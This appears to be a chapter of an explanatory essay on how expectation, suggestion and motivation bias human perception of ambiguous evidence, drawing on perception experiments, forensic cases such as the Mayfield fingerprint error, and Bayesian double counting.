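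Expectations can also come from recent experience. In *Learning What to See in a Changing World*, Schmack, Weilnhammer and colleagues (2016) ran two experiments with 31 people each. Participants heard a high or low tone, then saw a sphere of moving dots and reported whether it was rotating left or right. On most trials, depth cues made the direction clear, and the tone usually predicted it. The link between tones and directions reversed every 16 to 32 trials. On one trial in eight, the researchers removed the depth cues, so the sphere could equally well be rotating either way.

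| Source of the expectation | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The tone | 5.4 points | 6.2 points |
| Direction seen on the previous, unambiguous trial | 28.7 points | 39.6 points |
| Direction seen on the last ambiguous trial | 45.1 points | 28.2 points |

The figures show how much more often people saw the ambiguous sphere rotate in the expected direction than in the other one. A difference of 5.4 points means they saw the expected direction about 53% of the time and the other 47%. The tone therefore had a real but small effect, and what people had just seen mattered much more. This suggests that the order in which an observer reads a batch of records can affect the readings, even if nobody tells the observer what to expect.

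These experiments also give some evidence that expectation can change what people perceive, not only what they report. In the second experiment, participants decided on the direction before they knew which key would stand for it, so a habit of pressing one key can't explain the result. The tone's effect also remained when the researchers counted only trials in which participants were very sure of what they saw. But someone who could not tell which way the sphere was turning might still have picked the direction the tone suggested and then felt sure of it.

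### Hearing a song that isn't there

The best-known experiments on expectation and sound use the song "White Christmas". In 1964 the psychologists Theodore Barber and David Calverley asked people to listen for it when no one was playing it, and some reported hearing it. Merckelbach and van de Ven (2001), in *Another white christmas*, told 44 students that Bing Crosby's recording might be hidden in white noise, then played them the noise and asked them to press a button when they believed they heard the song. Fourteen students (32%) pressed it at least once. Van de Ven and Merckelbach (2003), in *The role of schizotypy, mental imagery, and fantasy proneness in hallucinatory reports*, repeated the task with 111 students, and 35% reported the song.

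Some participants may have pressed the button because they thought the researchers wanted them to. In the 2001 experiment, students who pressed it were no more sensitive to social demands than those who didn't, although a comparison of 14 people with 30 could easily miss a modest difference. The instructions also made it easy to press. *Psychosis proneness, loneliness, and hallucinations in nonclinical individuals*, a later study with wording based on the 2001 experiment, told people to press if they "think or believe" that they heard the song clearly.

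Scott and Leung (2025), in *I'm whispering a white Christmas*, tried to reduce this pressure. In two experiments, each with 42 Arabic-speaking women, participants saw a written word and then listened for it during 35 seconds of sound. The sound was either a babble of about 30 overlapping voices or noise with the same average mix of frequencies. The researchers told participants that the word might never occur and that they need never press the key to report it. The words were never present, but participants still reported hearing them, more often in the babble than in the noise. None realised this, and many were surprised to find out.

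Scott and Leung accept that social pressure may have raised the total number of reports, but point out that it doesn't explain why babble produced more reports than noise. They think that people are more likely to hear an expected word in a sound that could have hidden it, and babble hides speech better than noise does. A simpler explanation is that babble is made of speech, so it contains more fragments that resemble any given word. Either way, the reports depended on the sound as well as on the expectation.

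### Hearing a suggested phrase

Suggesting particular words can have a much larger effect. In 1994 David Bain, a young man in New Zealand, phoned the emergency services to say that he had found his parents and siblings dead. A court convicted him of murdering them, but he won a retrial, held in 2009. While preparing the recording of the call for the retrial, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing where nobody had noticed anything before. Phonetics experts on both sides agreed that the officer was mistaken, the court had the section removed from the recording, and the jury found Bain not guilty (Fraser and Kinoshita, 2021, *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*).

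Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011), in *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, used the recording to test what might have happened if the jury had seen the officer's transcript. They gave 190 people the evidence in stages and suggested the phrase to one of two groups. Fraser (2011) reported on a linguists' mailing list that virtually nobody heard the phrase unprompted, but about 30% of the first group heard it once the researchers had suggested it. About half of those still heard it after learning that the experts had rejected it. The other group met the phrase only in an explanation that it was wrong, yet 14% of them heard it at the end.

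People who heard the phrase were also more likely to think the caller was guilty. This correlation doesn't show which came first, since people who already suspected him may have been more willing to hear a confession. Participants who said at the start that they didn't trust the caller also tended to find him guilty at the end.

Ten years later, Fraser and Kinoshita played part of the call to 50 students. The students first listened with no suggestion, and then the researchers told them that some people heard a particular phrase. Half of the students got "I shot the prick" first and "I can't breathe" second, and the other half got the reverse order. The suggestions changed many students' minds twice within minutes. Of those who first got "I can't breathe", 84% accepted it, but about half of that group then accepted "I shot the prick". The share of students who heard no words fell from 38%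 before any suggestion to 14% after the first one.

Fraser (2018), in *'Assisting' listeners to hear words that aren't there*, ran a similar test with a poor-quality recording from a different murder trial. She invented the phrase "Adelaide bank account", which a few syllables in the recording vaguely resembled. For comparison, she used "At the start we made a pact", an inaccurate police transcription that had helped to secure a conviction.

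| Study | Suggested phrase | Heard before any suggestion | Heard after the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues | "I shot the prick" | Virtually nobody | About 30% |
| Fraser and Kinoshita | "I shot the prick" | 0 of 50 | About half |
| Fraser and Kinoshita | "I can't breathe" | About a third | 84% when suggested first |
| Fraser | "Adelaide bank account" | 1 of 76 | 37 of 37 |
| Fraser | "At the start we made a pact" | 0 of 76 | About 30% of 39 |

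The table also shows that suggested phrases were more persuasive when they fitted the sounds better, and 19 people wrote "bank account" without any prompting. Fraser warns against concluding from such agreement that the speaker said those words, because listeners who hear the same unclear sounds may make the same mistake.

### Voices in paranormal recordings

Some ghost hunters leave audio recorders running in supposedly haunted places and search the recordings for messages, which they call electronic voice phenomena. These searches resemble the White Christmas task because the listener expects a voice and listens for it in noise. In *Predictors of Hearing Electronic Voice Phenomena in Random Noise* (2020), Drinkwater, Denovan and colleagues showed 107 people examples of the supposed voices and then played them three minutes of pure noise. Thirty-nine of them (36%) reported voices, almost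 the same proportion as in the experiments with the song.

Nees and Phillips (2014), in *Auditory Pareidolia*, tested whether the word "paranormal" alone makes people hear more voices. They played students short clips from a ghost-hunting television programme, along with clear speech, speech obscured by noise, and pure noise. They told some students the study was about paranormal voices and others it was about understanding speech in noisy places. Nees (2015) reported the results in *Hearing ghost voices relies on pseudoscience and fallibility of human perception*.

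| Recording | Heard a voice, "paranormal" group | Heard a voice, "speech" group |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost-hunting clips | 48% | 34% |
| Speech obscured by noise | 58% | 40% |
| Clear speech | 99% | 99% |
| Pure noise | 1% | 1% |

In a rough signal detection analysis that treats the obscured speech as signal and the ghost-hunting clips as noise, d′ was about 0.2 in both groups, so neither group could tell the two apart well. The criterion, however, was lower in the "paranormal" group (−0.08) than in the "speech" group (0.33). The label seems to have made students more willing to report a voice without making them better at detecting one. When students heard a voice in a ghost-hunting clip, only 13% agreed on its exact words, and their versions matched those of the ghost hunters less than 1% of the time.

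However, the effect of the label may not be reliable. Nees and Phillips tested only 27 students. Williams and Blagrove (2022), in *Paranormal experiences, sensory-processing sensitivity, and the priming of pareidolia*, used the same clips with 61 people and found that those who expected paranormal voices did not report more voices than the others. The only sign of an effect was that the "paranormal" group heard more voices in the ghost-hunting clips than in the obscured speech, and the other group did not. Expecting some kind of voice may therefore have little effect, whereas the effects were large in each of the experiments with suggested phrases.

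The 1% rate for pure noise can't be compared directly with Drinkwater and colleagues' 36%, because the first is a share of clips and the second is the share of listeners who reported a voice at least once. The clips lasted about 0.6 seconds, so a listener who reported a voice in 1% of them would make about three reports in three minutes.

### When people stop checking

Observers may see no reason to recheck a result unless it surprises them. Wason's participants often settled on a rule after testing only a few sets of numbers that fitted their guess. This habit doesn't seem fixed, since Klayman and Ha cite experiments in which people tested more widely when they had plenty of attempts and no pressure to answer quickly.

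Fraser's 2018 experiment suggests that more careful checking can help a little. All 37 people who searched for "Adelaide bank account" said that they had heard it or thought they had. When invited to write down what they could hear, 30 of them did, and 24 of those (80%) included the full phrase. Writing a transcript seems to have made a few people more doubtful, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the other seven didn't write one.

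Uneven checking can cause errors even if every individual reading is fair. Suppose that an instrument gives a false "signal" on 20% of readings of an empty site, and that each reading is independent. An observer who expects a signal accepts the first positive reading, but repeats a negative one up to twice in case something went wrong. The chance of reporting a signal at an empty site is then

1 − 0.8³ = 49%

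instead of 20%. The opposite expectation causes the opposite error. If a real signal gives a positive reading 80% of the time, an observer who doubts it and demands three positive readings in a row will detect it only 0.8³ = 51% of the time. A fixed number of readings for every site, chosen in advance, would remove this bias.

### When expectation is legitimate

Prior beliefs are often right, so an observer shouldn't simply ignore them. Scott and Leung describe phoneme restoration, which occurs when researchers replace one speech sound in a recording with a cough. Listeners usually don't notice that the sound is missing, because they use the rest of the word to fill it in. They usually get the right word, even though they are mistaken about what the recording contains.

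People can also give a prior belief too little weight. In Schmack and colleagues' experiments, the tone correctly predicted the direction on about 86% of the unambiguous trials. If the ambiguous spheres had followed the same pattern, someone who always chose the predicted direction would have been right 86% of the time. The participants, who had to keep up with frequent reversals, chose it only about 53% of the time.

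As in the earlier formula, new evidence should multiply the prior odds by its likelihood ratio. Suppose that a detective already has evidence from elsewhere that a suspect confessed during a secretly recorded conversation, and puts the odds at 4 to 1. A colleague suggests which words to listen for, and the detective hears them. In Fraser and Kinoshita's experiment, about half of the listeners accepted a suggested phrase that the experts had rejected. Even if everyone would hear a phrase that the suspect really said, hearing it after a suggestion is only about 1/0.5 = 2 times as probable if it is there as if it is not. The odds should therefore become

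4 × 2 = 8 to 1

which raises the probability of a confession from 80% to 89%.

Now suppose that the detective tells a jury that, according to the recording, the odds of a confession are 8 to 1. The jurors have heard the same background evidence, so they also start at 4 to 1. If they treat the detective's 8 as fresh evidence, they get

4 × 8 = 32 to 1

or 97%. They have counted the background evidence twice, once in their own prior odds and once inside the detective's figure. The recording was worth a factor of 2, but they have given it a factor of 8.

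An observer who reports updated odds as if they were fresh evidence counts the prior odds twice. If the prior odds are O and the likelihood ratio is L, the result is O²L instead of OL. This mistake can turn evidence against a conclusion into evidence for it. If the observer and the jury both start with odds of 4 to 1, a recording with a likelihood ratio of ½ should lower them to 2 to 1. But if the observer passes on "2 to 1" as fresh evidence, the jury's odds rise to 8 to 1.

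In *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) modelled people who interpret ambiguous evidence according to what they already believe, then update their beliefs as if that interpretation were the evidence itself. They call this "double updating", and show that it produces confirmation bias and can drive two people who see the same evidence further apart. They also asked people online to interpret summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty, and report results consistent with the model.

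Suppose two analysts look at four uninformative images, each with a likelihood ratio of 1, which should leave their odds unchanged. One starts at 4 to 1 in favour of a wreck and the other at 4 to 1 against. If each reads every image as supporting their own view by a factor of 2, the first ends at 64 to 1 in favour and the second at 64 to 1 against.

Double counting is also hard to spot when one suggestion affects several parts of a record. After Fraser suggested "Adelaide bank account", 37% of those who transcribed the recording again also wrote "bank" in an earlier section. Only 3% of all listeners had written it there at first. A listener might take the second "bank" as independent support for the phrase, although it probably came from the same suggestion.

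An observer can avoid the mistake by reporting the likelihood ratio of 2 and letting others combine it with their own prior odds. This is difficult in practice because a listener who hears a confession can't tell how much of it came from the recording and how much from the suggestion. A transcript written before anyone suggested the words would help separate the two.

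## Does wanting a result change what is seen, or only what is reported?

Wanting a result changes what people report, but psychologists disagree about whether it also changes what they see. Most participants in the experiments on expectation had nothing to gain from either answer, whereas people who spend years and fortunes looking for a wreck badly want to find it. It therefore matters whether hope can distort an honest observer's reading.

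### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished between wanting an accurate conclusion, whatever it turns out to be, and wanting a particular one. People who want a particular conclusion cannot believe it at will, so they search their memory for facts and rules that would justify it to an impartial observer. They keep an "illusion of objectivity" because they don't realise that wanting a different conclusion would have brought different facts to mind.

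On this account, evidence limits how much wanting a result can affect a person's conclusion, and people often have to accept an unwelcome conclusion when the case for it is strong. An ambiguous record limits this effect less because more than one reading of it can be reasonably justified. Tony Romeo's argument that motion had distorted the wings in his sonar image was reasonable in this sense, although someone hoping for a rock would have had little reason to make it.

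Kunda also described an objection from critics in the 1970s that people might reach flattering conclusions because they expect them, rather than because they want them. An experiment on the effect of wishes therefore has to rule out expectation as the cause.

### Ambiguous figures with something at stake

Kunda wrote about how people reason, but Balcetis and Dunning (2006) claimed in *See What You Want to See* that wishes also act earlier, before an image reaches consciousness. In their first study, they told Cornell students that a computer would decide whether they drank fresh orange juice or a lumpy, foul-smelling green smoothie. Some students learned that a letter would mean juice and a number the smoothie, and others learned the reverse. For 0.4 seconds, the computer showed a figure that could be either a B or a 13, and then it appeared to crash. The experimenter asked whether anything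 had come up on the screen before the crash.

Balcetis and Dunning analyzed responses from 63 students after excluding 25 others, including 15 who noticed that the image was ambiguous. Of the 63, 50 named a figure, and 41 of those (82%) named the one that would bring them juice. Their other studies used a drawing that can be seen as either a horse's head or a whole seal. In some of these, the unpleasant outcome was eating canned beans or singing in front of other people.

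| Study | People | Reading counted | Share reporting it when hoping for it | Share reporting it when hoping for the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | B | 72% | 24% |
| 2 | 43 | Horse | 67% | 27% |
| 2, repeated with nothing at stake | 40 | Horse | 65% | 70% |
| 3 | 79 | Horse | 84% | 58% |
| 4 | 166 | Horse | 97% | 76% |
| 5 | 27 | Horse | 100% | 57% |

The version of Study 2 with nothing at stake helps to separate wishing from expecting. In the original, animals won or lost points, and after a run of losses only a horse (or, for half of the students, only a seal) could save them from eating the beans. Students might have expected a good animal simply because one seemed due. People in the repeat saw the same game and run of losses but knew they would not have to eat anything, and the points made no clear difference to what they reported. Even with a strong motive, most people who hoped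 for a seal in Studies 3 to 5 reported a horse.

The students may have seen only the animal they wanted, or they may have been unsure and given the convenient answer. In one of several checks, Balcetis and Dunning repeated the first study with a clear B or a clear 13, and all 28 students reported it correctly, including those for whom it meant the smoothie. This makes outright lying unlikely but does not exclude a milder bias, because denying a clear B is much harder than settling a doubt in one's own favour.

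In Study 3, a hidden camera filmed the students' eyes when two labels, "farm animal" and "sea creature", appeared on opposite sides of the screen. Students who hoped for a farm animal looked first at that label 63% of the time, compared with 31% of those who hoped for a sea creature. Balcetis and Dunning treated the first glance as outside conscious control. But the labels appeared 1.5 seconds after the drawing, which gave students time to choose an answer and then look at its label, and they had to answer quickly to avoid losing points.

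Study 4 measured how quickly students recognised words such as "cowboy" and "blubber". After seeing the drawing, those hoping for a horse were 318 milliseconds faster with farm words than with sea words, and those hoping for a seal were 105 milliseconds faster with sea words. This could mean that they saw the animal they wanted, but the task may have measured what they had on their minds more than what they saw. About three quarters of those hoping for a seal said they had seen a horse, and word speeds after the drawing were almost uncorrelated with the animal each person reported (r = 0.05).

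The final study is the most persuasive. After the drawing disappeared, but before the student said what it was, the experimenter claimed to have mixed up the rules, so that the animal the student had hoped for now meant the smoothie. A student who was just picking the convenient answer should have switched. All 13 who had hoped for a farm animal still reported a horse. Of the 14 who had hoped for a sea creature, four reported a seal, eight a horse and two nothing.

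This is good evidence that students were not choosing their answers at the last moment. The evidence that their hopes affected the earlier reading is weaker, because it rests on the four people who reported a seal. The probability of a split this uneven by chance is 0.039, and it would have been about 0.10 if one of the four had said "horse". The switch also doesn't show whether they saw a seal or decided, while still unsure, that it was probably a seal.

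### Firestone and Scholl's criticism

By 2016 psychologists had published more than 175 papers reporting that beliefs, desires or other mental states alter perception. In *Cognition does not affect perception*, Firestone and Scholl argued that none gave compelling evidence. They accepted that the reported results were often real, but thought a handful of ordinary mistakes could explain them.

Perception can be confused with judgement. People who call a target small may see it as small, or they may conclude that it must be small because their darts keep missing it. In one experiment, poor throwers gave smaller estimates of the target's size than better throwers did, but not when researchers had told participants beforehand that the darts were faulty. Those participants could blame the darts instead of the target.

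People may also adjust their answers to suit the situation. In a study Balcetis and Dunning reported in 2010, people threw a beanbag toward a gift card, and the closest throw won it. People threw short when the card was worth $25 but not when it was worth nothing, which Balcetis and Dunning took as evidence that desirable things look closer. When another team told people to hit the card instead, the throws became longer. People playing for $25 may have thrown short on purpose because they expected the beanbag to bounce.

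A third possibility is that a wish changes the input to vision but not how vision processes it. Someone who wants to see darkness can close their eyes, for example, without their desire affecting how vision works. Firestone and Scholl suggested that moving one's eyes or attention to a different part of an ambiguous figure is similar, and noted that the B/13 study had not measured attention. They admitted having less experimental support for this explanation than for the others.

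Whether wanting a result changes what is seen or only what is reported matters less to a sonar analyst than to a vision theorist. An analyst who looks only at the tail of a plane-shaped object may honestly see a plane, even if their visual system is working normally.

### A model that separates two kinds of bias

In an experiment reported in 2019, psychologists at Stanford University showed 30 people in a brain scanner blends of a face and a scene, and paid them 10 cents each time they correctly said which was stronger. Before each image, a supposed teammate or opponent bet 40 cents on one of the two. Participants won or lost the 40 cents according to which was really stronger, regardless of their own answer. The bets were right exactly half the time, so the best strategy was to ignore them, and wishful answers reduced participants' earnings.

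The participants still leaned towards the answer they hoped for. They became less likely to report a scene when an opponent bet on one, so the word "scene" itself cannot explain the bias. Participants with a stronger bias tended to earn less (r = −0.49). A second group of 28 people, tested outside the scanner, showed the same bias.

To find out where the bias arose, the researchers used a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts between two boundaries, one for each answer, and the person gives an answer when the total reaches its boundary. In this model, a response bias moves the starting point closer to the wanted answer, while a perceptual bias adds a steady drift towards it, as if the image contained more of what the person hoped to see.

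The proportion of each answer cannot separate the two. Put the boundaries at 0 and a, the starting point at z and the average drift at v, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time. The probability of reaching the upper boundary is then

(1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

which becomes z/a when there is no drift. With a = 2, an unbiased person starts at 1 and gives each answer half the time for an evenly mixed image. Moving the start to 1.1 gives the upper answer a probability of 1.1/2 = 55%. Leaving the start at 1 and adding a drift of 0.1 also gives 55%. Only the timing differs. The head start has most influence on quick answers and fades in slow ones, whereas the drift gives 55% at every speed.

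The Stanford researchers found that a model with both a biased starting point and a biased drift fitted best, although one with only a biased drift fitted almost as well. They also trained software to tell from activity in the visual cortex whether someone was looking at a face or a scene. For the same image, the software was slightly more likely to indicate a scene when the person wanted a scene (p = 0.04). This shift was larger in people whose answers were more biased. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating rewards, rose before the image appeared and was linked instead to the biased starting point.

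Later brain-imaging work is consistent with this. In *Trial-by-trial fluctuations in amygdala activity track motivational enhancement of desirable sensory evidence*, Paterson, Lyu and Leong (2021) linked amygdala activity to stronger sensory signals for the category participants wanted to see. The review *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing* concludes that motivation biases both perception and the choice of response, through different brain systems.

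Sceptics dispute both kinds of evidence. A response bias that grows during a trial would also look like drift in the model, as the Stanford researchers acknowledged. Brain activity can vary with where people look and what they are about to report, so a signal in the visual cortex need not mean the brain has interpreted the same input differently.

### Eye movements as a test

Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, tried to measure perception without relying on people's reports. In their second experiment, 20 people followed two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and reported which was faster. The eyes follow a moving object at close to the speed the person perceives. In the first block, which had no special reward, the eye movements and the reports agreed closely (r = 0.95).

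In the next block, half of the participants earned 10 cents for correctly choosing the first dot as faster and 1 cent for correctly choosing the second. The other half had the opposite rewards. If the reward changed the perceived speed, it should have changed both the reports and the eye movements.

Wolf and colleagues calculated a bias score from the speeds at which the two dots seemed equal. The average was 1.75 for the reports and 0.04 for the eye movements. A score of 1.75 means that a dot in the better-paid position could move about 0.9 degrees of visual angle per second more slowly than the other and still be chosen half the time. This is a bias of about 11%, since one dot in each pair moved at 8 degrees per second.

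The reward clearly affected the reports more than the eye movements. But the eye-movement scores varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 1.96, so the 95% confidence interval for their average runs from about −0.9 to 1.0. The experiment therefore excludes a perceptual bias as large as the bias in the reports, but not a bias half that size.

The payment scheme also makes the result less surprising. Wolf and colleagues note that participants earned the most by answering accurately, but this is true only if they could tell which dot was faster. If an observer thinks the better-paid answer is right with probability p, choosing it earns 10p cents on average, and choosing the other earns 1 − p. The better-paid answer is therefore the better choice whenever

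p > 1/11, or about 9%

so a participant who saw both dots perfectly fairly should still have leaned heavily towards the 10-cent answer. In the Stanford experiment, leaning brought no such benefit. The two results may not conflict, because one shows what people do when biased answers pay and the other shows what they do when they want something to be true.

The first experiment tested whether a reward makes people better at seeing something. Sixty people moved their eyes towards a disc, which split into two during the movement, one above the other. Each disc contained visual noise and, half of the time, a digit. One position usually held high digits and the other low ones, and correctly reporting a digit earned that many points. Participants also earned 5 points for correctly reporting "no digit" and lost 5 for a mistake.

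| | High-value position | Low-value position |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.24 | −0.09 |

People were slightly more sensitive at the high-value position, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.050). Their eyes also landed 0.3 degrees closer to it on average, and people detected digits better at positions closer to where their eyes landed. After Wolf and colleagues adjusted for where the eyes landed, the difference in sensitivity disappeared (p = 0.94). They also flashed faint striped patterns at the two positions on separate trials and found no sign that people were paying more attention to either one beforehand.

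Participants' gaze was not controlled in this experiment, so the results cannot prove that gaze caused the difference. The criterion was lower at the high-value position, but a shift in criterion does not establish whether people saw more digits or only reported more. The lower criterion was, however, close to the value that would have earned the most points. For a 7, a hit earns 7 points and a miss loses 5, a difference of 12. When there is no digit, the right and wrong answers differ by 10 points. The best threshold for the likelihood ratio is therefore 10/12 = 0.83. The matching criterion is the natural logarithm of that ratio divided by d′, or −0.18/0.63 = −0.29.

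The last two experiments returned to ambiguous figures, including the B/13 and the horse or seal (which Wolf and colleagues call a donkey or seal). Sixteen people first looked freely at the figures and pressed a button whenever their perception changed. Their eyes had usually moved to a different part of the figure by about 0.3 seconds before the press. This does not show whether the eye movement or the change in perception came first, because pressing a button also takes a few tenths of a second. Wolf and colleagues then asked the same people to see one version or the other, without mentioning eye movements, and the participants looked at different places for each version.

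The final experiment tested whether where people look affects what they report, by having 24 people look at one of two points while a figure appeared for about 0.3 seconds. Their reports shifted in the expected direction. A blend of a face and a house seemed evenly balanced at 43% face when people looked between the eyes, and at 49% face when they looked at part of the house. The effect was clear for the B/13 figure but not statistically significant (p = 0.107) for the horse/seal figure, which Balcetis and Dunning used in four of their five studies.

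Wolf and colleagues conclude that motivation "changes where we look, and what we say" but not how the brain interprets its input. Their results support the first part better than the second. The last two experiments offered no reward for seeing a particular figure, so they show only that gaze could have produced Balcetis and Dunning's results. The B/13 in the 2006 study was also only an inch wide and on the screen for 0.4 seconds, so participants had little chance to look at different parts of it. In the 2026 experiments it filled more than 10 degrees of the visual field, about four times as much as an inch-wide figure would at a typical viewing distance.

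The samples were small, and the researchers preregistered only the first of the four experiments, publishing its hypotheses and analysis plan before they collected data. They chose the sample size for the second after testing two people, whose results suggested an effect about ten times as large as the one they eventually found. The median bonus was only €1.70 in the first experiment and €8.40 in the second, which may not be enough to produce the kind of hope that leads someone to sell their property and buy a sonar vehicle.

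### What to do about it when reading records

An observer may falsely report a wreck because they saw one in the data, because they looked only at the parts that resembled one, or because they leaned towards the answer that was rewarded. Each error sends a ship to the wrong place, but a remedy for one cause may do nothing for the others.

If wishes influence observers by changing where they look, controlling what they inspect helps. A laboratory could require observers to examine every part of an image for a set time and to fix the zoom and contrast before they start, since changing these also changes the visual input. Telling everyone to look at the same spot would not be enough, because a fixed viewing point created its own bias in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, so observers have to inspect the features that would count against the reading they hope for.

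If wishes act on the answer, the rewards and the question matter more. Let A be the reward for correctly reporting a signal and B the reward for correctly reporting that there is none. With no penalty for mistakes, an observer earns the most by reporting a signal whenever its probability exceeds

B/(A + B)

If the rewards are equal, this threshold is one half. If only discoveries earn a prize, B is zero, and an observer always does best by reporting a signal. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no makes it harder to report a doubtful signal as a firm sighting, although a hopeful observer can still give too high a number.

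Kunda reviewed experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people made less biased judgements if he told them, before they saw the evidence, that they would have to justify their conclusions. Telling them afterwards had no effect. An analyst should therefore know before opening the file that the analysis will be reviewed. Kunda also warned that wanting to be accurate does not help people who have no better method available, and can make their reasoning worse.

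If the Stanford researchers are right that wishes also alter how people process an image, a fixed inspection routine and fair payment will not remove the whole bias. Where possible, hiding the wanted answer from the person interpreting the image would work against all three causes. Tony Romeo knew he hoped to find an Electra, but he could have given the image to sonar analysts who did not know what he was looking for and would earn the same fee whatever they reported.

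## Are trained experts protected?

Training makes experts better at reading faint records, but it does not stop outside information from influencing them. The size of that influence is less certain, because the two best-known experiments tested only five and six people. Most of the research concerns fingerprints, which make a good test because examiners routinely judge smudged, partial marks and researchers can secretly give them prints they have judged before.

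A fingerprint examiner compares a latent print, the mark left at a scene, with a clear print from a known person. The examiner looks mainly for points where a ridge ends or splits in two, and checks whether they appear in the same arrangement in both prints. The examiner can conclude that the same finger made both prints (an identification), that different fingers made them (an exclusion), or that the comparison is inconclusive.

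### The Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a latent print on a bag of detonators and sent a digital image of it to the FBI. An FBI examiner marked seven points on it, and a computer searched millions of stored prints and returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The examiner identified the print as Mayfield's, a second examiner confirmed this, and a unit chief agreed.

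The Spanish police told the FBI on 13 April that their own comparison was negative. The FBI stood by its result and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May a court-appointed expert also identified the print as Mayfield's, and the same day the Spanish police announced that it belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody, and the FBI formally apologised, according to a report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

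The office's earlier report, *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), had already investigated the error. Its chapter on the causes, *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, starts with the coincidence that ten points in the latent print agreed in position with points on both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's. The investigators found no earlier report of more than eight or nine such points in prints from different people. The computer search made such a coincidence more likely because it picks out the stored prints that most resemble the latent one, including those most likely to confuse an examiner.

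The examiner then made the resemblance look stronger than it was. He charted 15 matching points, but five of them matched nothing on Daoud's finger. Those five lay in blurred or ambiguous parts of the latent print, and he had marked none of them before he saw Mayfield's print. He also changed five of the seven points he had marked for the computer search, reclassifying four as a different type and moving the other by one ridge. Each change brought the latent print closer to Mayfield's. Daoud's print later showed that four of the five original markings had been right.

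The Office of the Inspector General called this circular reasoning. The examiner used Mayfield's print to decide what the latent print showed, then counted the result as evidence that the prints matched. This is a form of the double counting described earlier.

The FBI also relied on very small details, such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges. The unit chief found one pair of dots "very persuasive", but the dots appeared in only one of Mayfield's stored prints and were missing from another impression of the same finger made on the same day. The examiners counted the details that agreed and treated those that disagreed as distortion, as Tony Romeo did with the tail and wings in his sonar image. An Interpol guide suggests a test for this habit. If an examiner would dismiss a difference in a blurred area, a similarity in the same area should not count either.

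The influence of other examiners' conclusions is less clear. The second FBI examiner knew what the first had decided. The Office of the Inspector General found no compelling evidence that this had biased him, partly because the court's expert, who was under no pressure to agree with FBI colleagues, made the same mistake. But the court had asked that expert to review the FBI's identification, so he also knew the expected answer. His agreement suggests that the mistake could happen without pressure from colleagues, though it does not rule out an effect of expectation.

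Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. The examiners did not know this when they made the identification, but they had learned it by the time the Spanish police disagreed. One of them admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising. The investigators concluded that this knowledge probably contributed to the failure to reconsider, although the main causes were the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence.

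### Testing examiners on their own decisions

The Mayfield case shows how experts can go wrong, but not how often. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested five examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested at an unspecified time in the following year. A colleague gave each of them a pair of prints, describing it as the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. Each pair was actually one that the same examiner had identified as a match in a real case about five years earlier. Two other experts, who didn't know about the study, confirmed that all five pairs were matches.

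The researchers told the examiners to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One still called the pair a match, three called it a definite non-match and one said there was too little information to decide.

The experiment had no control condition in which examiners saw an old pair again without a misleading story, and people sometimes change their minds anyway. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, measured how often this happens by giving 72 examiners 25 pairs they had judged seven months earlier. The examiners did not know they had seen the pairs before and received no case information. The table compares what happened to correct identifications in the two studies.

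| Study | Identifications retested | Identified again | No conclusion | Changed to exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulery and colleagues, no case information | 265 | 236 (89%) | 20 (8%) | 9 (3%) |
| Dror and colleagues, "known mismatch" | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If each of the five examiners had an 11% chance of changing an answer for no particular reason, the probability of at least four doing so would be about 1 in 1,500. Ordinary inconsistency is therefore an unlikely explanation if the pairs were typical, but less unlikely if they were hard. Ulery and colleagues' examiners repeated only 69% of the identifications they had rated difficult, compared with 92% of the others. With a 31% chance of changing, the probability of at least four changes rises to about 3.5%. However, most of the changes Ulery and colleagues saw were to "no conclusion", whereas three of the five examiners in the earlier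 study reversed their answers completely.

The misleading story probably did affect the examiners, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Four of the five examiners changed their conclusions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 99% for the proportion who would change. Dror and colleagues argued that if they had tested ten times as many people and nobody else had changed, the result would still show that about 10% of experts were susceptible. This argument fails because Ulery and colleagues' examiners changed 11% of their identifications without any misleading information.

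The story was also unusually strong. An examiner who believed it had good reason to say that the prints probably came from different people. The error was to present that conclusion as a judgement of the prints alone.

In *Why Experts Make Errors* (Dror and Charlton, 2006), six fingerprint examiners each rejudged eight pairs of prints from their own past cases, half of which they had originally called matches and half exclusions. For some pairs, the researchers added details, such as a confession, that suggested the opposite of the original answer. The other pairs served as controls. Four examiners changed a total of six of the 48 decisions, and the other two changed none.

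The Scotsman reported that the false information had led four examiners to change their minds, but that information cannot explain every change. Each examiner received it for four pairs, so in total they made 24 judgements with it and 24 without. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) report in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that examiners changed 17% of the judgements made with it, or four of the 24. The other two changes were among the 24 judgements made without it (8%).

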